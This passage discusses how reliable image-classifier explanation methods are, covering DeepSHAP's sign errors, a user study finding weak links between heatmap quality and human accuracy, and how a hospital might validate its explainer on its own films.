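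Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same faults in a network trained on ordinary photographs. In the designed task, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, had located the relevant pixels but confused those that counted for the prediction with those that counted against it. On the photographs, it again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This suggests that DeepSHAP has the same fault on photographs, but without a reference, nobody can rule out that the network does treat those pixels differently.

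Whether an explanation helps people is a separate question. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, had 320 online participants judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. They compared participants' accuracy with how well the heatmaps matched boxes people had drawn around the objects. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. As few as two participants may have seen a given picture with a given heatmap, which would make accuracy on single pictures noisy and weaken any correlation. Still, on ImageNet, heatmaps from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier helped participants about as much as real explanations did.

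The hospital can make the fourth premise more plausible by building its tests from its own films, with the same type of network and training procedure as the classifier it uses. It should plant several kinds of feature, including faint and scattered ones, and fix the explainer's settings before seeing the results. It can then take a sample of explanations from its classifier, edit the highlighted regions as realistically as possible, and run the classifier again. This measures the effect of those regions directly, so for those films the hospital no longer has to assume that the test results transfer.
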